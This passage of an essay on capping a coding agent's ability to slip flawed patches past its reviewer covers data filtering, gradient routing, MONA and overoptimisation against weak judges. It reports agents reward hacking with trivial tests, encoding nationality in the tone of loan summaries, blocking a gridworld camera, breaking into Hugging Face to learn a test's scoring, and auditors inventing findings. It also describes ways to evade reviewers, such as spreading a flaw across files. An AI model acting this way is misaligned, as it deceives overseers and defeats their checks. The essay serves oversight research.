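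Another of the tests may matter more to a supervisor. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. The same training didn't change the filtered models' biothreat scores. So a company could lose its protection through routine training if it used circuit breaking to suppress a skill in its coding agent, but probably not if it filtered the skill out of the training data.

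In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* on LessWrong, O'Brien later worried that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" and should have stressed that filtering is insufficient for models whose weights anyone can download. He argues that anyone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run many more, and that the main obstacle is getting good data. This objection applies less to a company that keeps its agent's weights private.

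Discarding whole documents throws away harmless articles that may contain only one sentence on the forbidden subject, and a filter can also miss that sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They labeled a sample of text with a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features with plain descriptions, such as "references to health and medical information". They then trained a small classifier on those labels and used it to mark the medical tokens in the whole collection. During the model's training, they replaced each marked token with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict anything at that position.

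After token filtering, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Restoring its medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens as restoring the knowledge that RMU had suppressed.

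The side effects were small. The model got slightly worse at biology, which borders on medicine, and no worse at other subjects. It could still learn to decline medical questions. After the same training, it declined them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. But filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who taught such a model to avoid the missing subject as a whole would still struggle to give it different rules for different parts.

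### Confining knowledge to a part that can be deleted

Filters make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues note that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of its targets, but that only 44% of the text it flags is actually a target. A stricter filter lets less of the forbidden subject through but discards more good text. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that is less affected by such errors. The model trains on everything, but the developer controls which part of the network learns from which text, and later deletes the part that learned the forbidden subject.

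In one early test, researchers picked 20 tokens related to virology and directed what a model learned from them into 80 units in each of its first eight layers. They then deleted those units and tried to retrain the model on virology. Even after that, the model's error on text about biological threats had risen by 0.182, compared with 0.032 on general text. Directing what the model learned from just 20 tokens had also concentrated a good deal of related knowledge in the deleted units.

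Shilov and colleagues refined the method. They reserve a small part of every layer, in one experiment one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

- When text is clearly about the forbidden subject, only the reserved part learns from it.
- When text is clearly about something else, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
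- When the label is uncertain, the whole network runs and learns as usual.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

Text that might teach the unwanted skill can be left unlabelled, and the rest of the network can learn from it. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled, and then deleting the part of the network reserved for Spanish. The model was left with only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in Spanish, it also absorbs most of what the unlabelled Spanish teaches. The leakage into the rest of the network shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

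In the Wikipedia experiment, the model relearned biology as slowly as the one trained on strictly filtered data, but needed about 5% more computation to reach the same level on general subjects. All these models were tiny, with at most 254 million parameters.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by adding a separate removable module for each sensitive subject. Their main experiment used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be switched on or off when the model runs, so one training run gives a developer every combination of these subjects. With complete labels, the method's results were close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

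When only half the data was labelled, removing modules worked better than filtering. A model without its modules predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model that had done 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. General knowledge of language helps a model predict text on any subject, which helps explain why even the lower figure is 60%. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a forbidden skill overlaps heavily with a wanted one. They also don't know whether later training, such as reinforcement learning, would strengthen or weaken the separation.

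### Looking up what is missing, or working it out

Removing knowledge from a model does little if the model can get it while it works. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave them to their models, each with the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other, but no combination withstood both further training and supplied text.

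A coding agent that never learned how to disguise a back door could read about it online or find examples in the company's own records of past attacks. O'Brien and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring, for open-weight models, that a person with a search engine could find the same material anyway. That doesn't help a supervisor, because here the model itself does the searching.

A model might also look for information about how it is judged. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Leaving such information out of pretraining would not have stopped agents that could obtain it themselves.

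A more basic objection is that a good enough reasoner can work out what it was never taught. Bostrom made this point about an AI confined to peptide chemistry, and it applies strongly to deception. An agent that can program and knows that reviewers get tired can probably work out that a flaw spread over six files is harder to spot than a flaw in one. It might also learn this by trial and error, if training rewards it whenever a patch is approved and a few bad patches get through by luck.

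The best reply is that reasoning can't supply every kind of missing knowledge. The agent can't deduce which model the company uses as its reviewer, what instructions that model has, or which patches get a second look. It has to find these things out, and the supervisor can notice its searches and failed attempts. Even where the agent could work out a strategy by reasoning, it would have to do so again for each task, which takes more computation than remembering one and may leave a trace in its chain of thought.

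Comparisons across model sizes also give some evidence that general ability doesn't make up for missing knowledge. If it did, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models should narrow as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that it widened between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues found the same up to 5 billion. But these comparisons mostly measured how well the models predicted text on the missing subject, which doesn't let a model reason at length or run experiments. They are therefore weak evidence about a frontier model that can spend hours on a problem.

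### Removing what helps a model evade oversight

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering can remove precise scientific knowledge from a model because that knowledge comes from a small share of documents. They suggest it works less well on general tendencies, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, which don't depend on particular facts. Filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to manipulate. The skills that defeat a supervisor fall at different points between precise knowledge and general tendencies.

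Knowledge of how developers monitor AI systems is the most like biology, because much of it comes from a recognisable body of research papers and blog posts. An early proposal, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, argued that developers would lose little by leaving this material out, because it is a tiny fraction of the training text and developers already discard other text for weaker reasons.

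O'Brien, Spencer Kitts, Cameron Tice and Alek Westover pretrained models from scratch with and without text on strategies for subverting oversight and the defences against them. The models trained without this text knew significantly less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. This seems to be the closest any experiment has come to the cap a supervisor would want. The next step would be to give both kinds of model a chance to slip flawed patches past a reviewer, and see whether the reviewer catches more of those from the filtered models.

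The material to filter also keeps growing. O'Brien points out that, without filtering, future models will train on detailed post-mortems of the Hugging Face break-in. Publishing less would deprive people of information they need to improve their defences.

Awareness of being tested is probably harder to remove. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguish tests from real use somewhere in their internal processing. This awareness also appears to grow with model size, so it is unlikely to fade by itself. Even a model trained on no text about testing might recognise a test from details such as odd customer names or suspiciously tidy files. Making tests more realistic may therefore help more than removing knowledge from the model.

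Persuasion is a poor candidate for removal. A model can learn it from advertisements, novels, court judgments and ordinary arguments, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that tried to remove it. It also overlaps with the ability to explain a patch clearly, which the reviewer needs the agent to have. A company worried about a persuasive agent could more easily withhold the agent's description of each patch until the reviewer has read the code.

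Some filtering changes what a model tends to do but not what it can do, so, like refusal training, it is useful but isn't a cap. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI from a model's training text, then asked the model to choose between good and bad conduct in invented situations. It chose the bad option 31% of the time, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. When they kept the discussion and added invented stories of well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text, the model chose the bad option 9% of the time.

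A model that has never read about AI misbehaviour may also be worse at spotting it, and would be less help to researchers working on the problem. Likewise, a coding agent that knows nothing about security holes will probably write more of them by accident.

Removable modules might solve part of this problem. Roland and colleagues propose switching a sensitive module on for trusted customers and off for everyone else. A company could do the same with its own models, giving the reviewer the module on disguised attacks and running the agent without it. The reviewer would then know something the agent does not, even if the two were otherwise the same model. This would work only if knowledge of how to disguise an attack can be separated from knowledge of how to write secure code, which nobody has yet tested.

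## Does a shorter reward horizon prevent plans the supervisor cannot follow?

Even if a company can't keep its coding agent from knowing how to disguise a harmful change, it can avoid training the agent to spread one over several patches. A shorter reward horizon removes the training reward for doing so, whether or not anyone can spot the plan.

### When harmless steps add up

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the developer would reject if they understood it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacking in *MONA*. In single-step hacking, one bad action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In multi-step hacking, a bad strategy earns a high reward through a combination of two or more steps, none of which would have been enough alone.

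Multi-step hacks are probably much harder to catch. An early step can weaken the checks that a later step will face, and a long plan can lead into situations that no person has seen before. In the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, top players took move 37 for a blunder, and people understood that it was brilliant only after the game. The rules of Go settle who won, so people can judge a baffling move by its result. If a baffling change to a company's software scores well, the reviewer might not be able to tell whether it is brilliant or has exploited a flaw in the scoring.

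Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which fails if nobody notices.

### How MONA trains each step

Farquhar's team, at Google DeepMind, proposed a method that doesn't depend on noticing. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, where "myopic" means short-sighted. In a task with T steps, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the first action to increase

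r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1) r_T,

where r₁ is the reward at step 1, r₂ the reward at step 2, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Through this sum, credit for a good result at step 10 flows back to step 1, even if nobody at the time saw the point of what the agent did there. MONA trains the first action to increase only

r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is the supervisor's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. At step 2, training counts only r₂ + a₂. No credit passes back from later steps.

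Setting the discount factor γ to zero would also cut off later rewards, but the agent would then have no reason to do groundwork. The supervisor's approval gives it a reason, provided the supervisor can see what the groundwork is for.

The training procedure changes little. The agent works through the whole task as usual. The training software then splits the record into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and trains the agent on each step as if it were a complete task.

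The supervisor can base its approval on the agent's explanation, a panel of forecasters or weeks of research. It must not use what happened after the action, because the agent could then gain from a plan that the supervisor didn't understand.

Suppose the coding agent has to fix a bug on Monday and speed up the log-in page on Thursday. On Monday it can make a plain fix, or it can also move a permission check into a settings file. If it makes the plain fix, the best score it can get on Thursday is 0.6. If it moves the check, it can switch the check off on Thursday with one line, which makes the page much faster. The reviewer sees a tiny change and an excellent speed test, and gives it 1.0. These scores are invented.

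| Monday's patch | Reward for fixing the bug | Reviewer's approval | Thursday's reward | Total in ordinary training (γ = 1) | Total for Monday in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fix | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Fix and moved check | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours moving the check, while MONA favours the plain fix. The reviewer only has to see no benefit in the extra change and mark the patch down a little. It doesn't have to guess what the settings file is for.

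MONA would still reward switching off the check on Thursday if an engineer had moved it months earlier for a good reason, because that would be a single-step hack. More generally, Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the present state, the present reward and the approval. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the reviewer about the patch under review.

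### Three places to cheat

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments where an agent could gain by cheating over several steps. They gave ordinary training and MONA the same supervision, so the two differed only in whether rewards from later steps reinforced earlier actions.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for long code. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to give it room to improve.

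After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent was cheating heavily. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with a list already in order, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. MONA agents earned less measured reward, but their programs did better on high-quality tests kept out of training.

This result also bears on process supervision, which means scoring each step of a model's work as well as the final output. The ordinarily trained agent also received a score for its tests, but it learned to write tests that both satisfied the judge and made the next step easy. Scoring every step was therefore not enough while rewards from later steps could still reinforce earlier ones.

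In the second environment, the same model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to grant the loan after reading only its own summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct answer, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. The reward was +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

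The ordinarily trained agent scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and the same finances as worrying when the applicant was English. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap did not affect its performance.

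A further check suggests that this was a plan over two steps. The researchers had an untrained copy of the model make the decision using the agent's summaries. Early in training, the slanted summaries swayed the copy almost as much as they swayed the agent. Later, the agent became better than the copy at picking up the hints in its own summaries, so the two steps had begun to work together.

The third environment was a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The task ended when the camera detected a box entering the hole, so the agent was supposed to deliver only one. The agent trained with MONA did this. An agent trained with a longer horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, which earned almost twice the reward.

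The team also ran this test with a small neural network and released the data. Using those data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the ordinarily trained agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. The approval it received came from a program that already contained the right way to do the task, which is far more than a real supervisor can offer.

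Another environment, which the team left out of the main results, was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes hiding their price limits in the size of an opening bid, but never settled on it. The researchers mostly blame their training set-up. Still, ordinary training doesn't lead agents to every profitable plan, and where it did, the team had designed the environments to bring such plans out.

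### What the agent gives up

An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained on the full sum of rewards. The MONA agent lost all reward above 0.4 in the loan task and about one point out of two in the grid.

These results don't show how much useful work a company would lose by shortening the reward horizon. In all three environments, the extra reward from long-range planning came from cheating, so losing it was an improvement. The loss would matter in tasks where long-range training finds something good that the supervisor would not have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably never have produced AlphaGo's move 37, because no person would have approved of it in advance. For the coding agent, the equivalent might be an odd-looking reorganisation that makes the next twenty patches simpler. The reviewer can approve it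 if the agent can explain the benefit, but otherwise training won't encourage it.

In theory the loss could be zero, because MONA provably finds the best possible strategy if the approval correctly reflects how well things would go after each action under perfect play. A more modest theorem assumes that the supervisor can correctly estimate how well things would go if a particular expert took over after each action. An agent that always picks the action with the best estimate then does at least as well as the expert, and may do better. So MONA doesn't limit an agent to copying its supervisor, although supervisors who can make such accurate estimates are probably rare.

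In the grid, the researchers tested the effect of poor estimates by adding random noise to the approval, and found that the agent then needed a longer reward horizon to do the task reliably. MONA has an in-between version that allows this. It counts actual rewards for a fixed number of steps, adds the supervisor's approval at the end, and ignores everything later. Even with very noisy approval, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent did well without cheating, but longer horizons brought the cheating back.

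A developer can't count on finding a suitable reward horizon by adjusting it gradually. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91, because the second step makes a bad path look attractive.

Some harms also come from horizons that are too short. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for people's well-being, argues that rewarding a chatbot turn by turn favours staying agreeable and keeping the conversation going. It describes a conversation that spiralled, in which the chatbot kept going even when the user asked for a sanity check. Well-being changes slowly and is hard to observe, so raters who score single replies probably miss most of it. MONA's approval could help if raters thought about the user's next month, but they would have to guess how it would go.

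Liang and colleagues have proposed showing raters a simulation of what happens after a piece of advice, which would make the raters harder to flatter. Farquhar and colleagues object that this would make multi-step hacks possible again, and would rather reduce flattery by supervising each step better. Whether flattery or a hidden multi-step plan does more harm probably depends on the product. Flattery may be the greater risk in a chatbot that gives advice, while a hidden plan may be the greater risk in an agent that can change a company's software.

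### How the long horizon comes back

The most direct way to undo MONA is to let the approval depend on results. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the judge's opinion of each summary with the outcome of a decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. Freezing the copy kept the agent from coordinating with its later self, but the agent still learned to slant its summaries so that the copy used nationality without mentioning it, and the cheating returned.

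The same thing could happen in the invented example. Suppose the company finds its reviewer's forecasts unreliable and replaces Monday's approval with the score that Thursday's patch later received. The plain fix now gets a reward of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and the moved check gets 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. Training still optimises one step at a time, but it again favours the two-step plan.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the supervisor asks whether an action would help if the supervisor had to finish the task alone. This is very restrictive, so they generally prefer that the supervisor predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. Asking a stronger forecaster is riskier. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the slant in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score, and the supervisor would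 then approve the summary without knowing the reason for their prediction. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the supervisor waits for the real result, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Developers have a strong reason to drift towards that end, because results are often easier to get than careful opinions. According to *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), agents on long tasks typically learn only from the final outcome when rewards are sparse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, finds that nearly all the work it covers on rewarding single steps is designed to avoid having people label them. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to estimate each step's contribution by working backwards from the final result. A developer could easily mistake these scores for approval because every step gets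 one, but they contain information about the final result, which MONA has to keep out.

The way a developer chooses between agents can also bring back the long horizon. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had a simple agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round, but cooperating added a full point to the next one. Training counted only the current round, so the agent should have learned to defect, and it nearly always did.

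Then they added an outer loop, training many agents side by side and regularly replacing the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Cooperation is harmless here, but it raises an agent's reward only in later rounds, which training was not supposed to optimize for. A company would add a similar loop if it trained twenty coding agents with MONA and each month kept the ones whose projects seemed to be going best.

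In three of five runs with another learning method, Q-learning, agents cooperated 80–90% of the time without any outer loop. These agents usually repeated their last move, so they mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, which earned 0, and defection follow defection, which earned −½. Cooperation therefore looked at least as good as defection, although defecting would have earned more in any given round. A coding agent that always builds on its own earlier patches could pick up a similar habit, because it mostly sees the results of its usual behaviour in a codebase shaped by that behaviour.

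Krueger and colleagues tried moving each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent got any later reward its actions produced. In their simplest tests, this nearly stopped agents from acting for later rewards, but it did not work well in a simulated news service, where agents could improve their scores by changing what readers liked. A company could try the same thing by rotating its agents between projects.

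A model may have long-range goals that its reinforcement learning never rewarded. Pretraining scores a model on one word or word fragment at a time, yet models learn to write coherent essays. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that if developers give a model a lasting character, it may pursue multi-step hacks for its own reasons. MONA would not reward these hacks, but it would not necessarily prevent them.

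The MONA paper also tested whether the method could remove an existing habit. In the grid experiment, MONA trained an agent that always blocked the camera to do the task properly, in about as many steps as a new agent needed. But that agent showed its habit in every round of training. If a model's long-range goal never affected what it did in training, MONA would have nothing to correct.

### What later work has tried

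To explore where approval would come from in practice, Heath reran the simplest version of the camera experiment with approval learned from examples instead of the all-knowing approval. One simple classifier estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to lead to cheating, and the difference between the two estimates served as the approval.

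In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or a cheating one. The experiment therefore leaves open whether an imperfect judge's approval can teach the task without also teaching the hack.

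No developer appears to have published a test of MONA on a frontier model, though one may have run one privately. The original language-model experiments used a small, now outdated model on tasks with only two steps, and the evidence on longer tasks comes from a gridworld. These results are weak support for using MONA on an agent that takes a hundred steps in a real codebase.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still catch most reward hacking by monitoring and MONA wasn't yet worth the loss of performance. They made an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable. They compare training an agent against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because what survives is whatever the monitor can't detect. In their example, an agent that makes money by sending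 out malicious software learns to compress the code so that a scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would have no incentive to learn this, since doing so wouldn't look useful to the supervisor.

The advice to hold off on MONA predates the break-in at Hugging Face. Such an attack takes many steps, so the case for trying MONA is stronger now than it was then.

### A short horizon is not a short run

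A limit on the reward horizon doesn't limit how long an agent may work. The agent in the grid could make up to 50 moves while training counted only one at a time. Conversely, an agent that runs only briefly can have a very long reward horizon. For example, a company could stop its coding agent after ten minutes but reward it for the state of the software a year later.

A time limit on each run gives the reviewer less to read and limits how much the agent can do before somebody looks. But it doesn't change what training rewards, and the agent can continue a plan from one run to the next by leaving something behind in the code. Preventing that would require limits on memory and tools.

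Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combined both limits in a theoretical design. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room and exchanges text with a human operator. It tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode, which ends when a time limit runs out or the operator opens the door. The agent can plan without restriction within the episode, but it gains nothing by sending the operator out to act in the world, because its rewards for the episode are final by the time the operator leaves.

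The agent still has to believe that outside events can't affect its reward. It might suspect that its true reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after leaving the room. Cohen and colleagues address this by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to predict an episode. They assume that a model in which outside events affect the reward needs more memory than one in which they don't. With this and some other assumptions, they prove that the agent will probably lose interest in the outside world eventually, while earning at least as much reward as a human mentor. The proof doesn't establish how the agent behaves before then, and the design would need far too much computation to build.

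As Cohen and colleagues note, even this agent would have an incentive to give convincing answers rather than correct ones, so the operator must still be able to judge them.

MONA also requires a lot of reviewing on long runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit to steps, found that researchers had tested them on tasks of 5 to 30 turns, while real coding agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more. It warns that estimating credit for each turn becomes resource-intensive and unreliable at that length. MONA avoids this calculation because it doesn't pass credit between steps, but someone has to approve every step. If a reviewer needed, hypothetically, two minutes per step, one attempt at a 100-step task would take more than three hours to review, and training needs many attempts. In practice, another model would have to approve most of the steps.

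The company could save effort by making each step larger, such as a whole day's work. But MONA does not protect against a plan that begins and ends within one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping steps small enough for the supervisor to judge accurately, and safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. A more capable agent can do more in one step, so steps have to shrink as agents improve unless the supervisor improves too. They say the right step size for agents far beyond human ability is uncertain and may be very restrictive.

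## How hard can a model be optimised against a weaker judge?

A coding agent trained with MONA gains nothing from plans spread over several patches, but it can still learn to write the single patch its reviewer likes best. The longer the company trains it on the reviewer's verdicts, or the more drafts the agent can choose from, the weaker a good verdict is as evidence of the patch's quality. This happens even if the reviewer is no less competent than before.

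### Why the best-scoring draft disappoints

Suppose the reviewer's score for a patch is the patch's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a bell curve with an average of zero. Among patches that score s, the average quality is then

s × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If quality and error vary equally, half of any score is error on average. Across patches picked at random, the errors cancel out. But suppose the agent writes 16 drafts and submits the one with the highest score. If quality has a standard deviation (its typical spread) of 1, that draft scores about 2.5 on average, while its average quality is only about 1.25. Picking the highest score favours drafts that the reviewer happens to overrate, even though the reviewer is as accurate as before.

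Extra drafts still help in this simple model, because quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that the simple model therefore can't explain why quality eventually falls. Quality falls only if the judge becomes less reliable as the work becomes more unusual. The paper gives the example of a judge that learned from examples in which longer answers were always better, and so may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Optimisation pushes answers towards such extremes, where the judge has seen few examples.

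### Where more selection starts to hurt

Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI measured this decline. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead, which is a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's judgements, optimised a language model for a smaller one's score, and used the large one to check the results.

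They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by its KL divergence from the original. If the original gives an output x the probability Q(x) and the optimised model gives it P(x), the KL divergence is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Let d be its square root. For best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the true gain in quality followed

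d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the judge and the method. Roughly, α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how fast the judge's mistakes reduce the gain.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance the gain falls back to zero, so the draft the company selects is on average no better than its first.

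For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With 16 drafts that is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, so d, its square root, is about 1.35. The table compares two invented judges, both with α = 1. The stronger has β = 0.25 and the weaker has β = 0.5.

| Drafts | d | Gain with the stronger judge | Gain with the weaker judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
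| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 40,000 | 3.10 | 0.70 | −1.70 |

With the stronger judge, sixteen drafts give 90% of the possible gain, and the best number is 147. With the weaker judge, the gain peaks at about six drafts, is already lower at sixteen, and has disappeared at 147.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The curve can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach a similar result, so a company can't apply a limit worked out for one method to the other.

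Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it on up to 60,000. They found that β shrank smoothly as the judge got larger. The size of the model they were optimising mattered much less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the judge overrated them by almost the same amount. That suggests limiting optimisation pressure rather than the model's general ability, although the experiment compared only two sizes. They also warned that neither model could deliberately manipulate its judge, and that a model with that ability might not follow these curves.

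These were GPT-3 models, and the curves are now mainly of historical interest. Later experiments have found similar behaviour, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted those results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

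Developers still run into the problem with much stronger judges. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. When a judge scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Training worked better when the judge chose between two investigations, although half the training cases had to come from harmless models to keep false alarms rare. A company could likewise have its reviewer compare two patches instead of scoring each one separately.

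### Stopping early and staying close

The most obvious remedy is to stop training when quality peaks. To find the peak, the company needs a better judge that it uses sparingly, because the weaker judge's score usually keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. Senior engineers might spend a day rating a sample of patches after each stage of training, and end the training when their ratings stop improving. If the company also trained the agent on those ratings, they would gradually become unreliable too.

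Developers often use a KL penalty instead. Training then maximises the judge's score minus λ times the KL divergence from the original model, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In Gao and his colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like early stopping. At any given KL divergence, it raised the judge's score but not the true quality. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

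A company can also replace the judge as training goes on. If it trains k reward models in turn on fresh human verdicts, and uses each for an equal share of the distance, the reinforcement learning formula gives an extra gain of

βd log k.

This assumes that every new judge has the same α and β and that the distances add up, and it must fail for very large k. Replacing the judge also doesn't remove ordinary random error, which belongs to the α term. But each new reward model can at least be trained on the unusual outputs that the last one scored wrongly.

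### Choosing at random from the good options

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a limit whose guarantee doesn't depend on the judge. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximiser takes the highest-scoring action, however strange. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base policy, a trusted way of choosing actions. It ranks the base policy's possible actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from those at random, in proportion to how often the base policy would choose them.

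No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. Expected harm is a sum of each action's harm multiplied by its probability, so

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base policy,

as long as no action counts as negative harm. The bound holds even if the judge gives every harmful action the highest score.

Suppose one in a million patches that the company's engineers submit is disastrous, and the agent picks from the best 1% of the patches they might have written. Then q = 0.01, and the chance of disaster is at most 100 × 1/1,000,000, or one in ten thousand, per decision.

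Over ten thousand decisions, that limit allows one disaster on average. If each decision independently carries the full risk, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%, compared with about 1% for the engineers. The company could instead apply the limit to the whole series, by choosing at random from the best tenth of complete runs of ten thousand patches. The risk would then be at most 10%, ten times the engineers' 1%, but the company would have to generate many complete runs for fairly mild selection.

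Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. The best of 16 drafts can be harmful only if at least one of the 16 is, so choosing it carries at most 16 times the risk of a single draft. A company can also imitate a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 drafts and picking at random from the ten best. Training a network to be a quantilizer is harder, and a comment in Forethought's newsletter describes it as an open problem.

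The guarantee covers harm but not usefulness. If engineers would almost never write a particular brilliant patch, a quantilizer with a moderate q will almost never submit it. The guarantee also relies on the base policy being safe in every situation the agent might meet.

### When a few errors are enormous

A model under a KL limit, which is meant to keep it close to familiar behaviour, can stay close on average and still exploit a judge's rare, very large mistakes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the outcome depends on how quickly the chance of an error shrinks as the error gets larger. If the error is heavy-tailed, that chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so enormous errors are less rare than one might expect.

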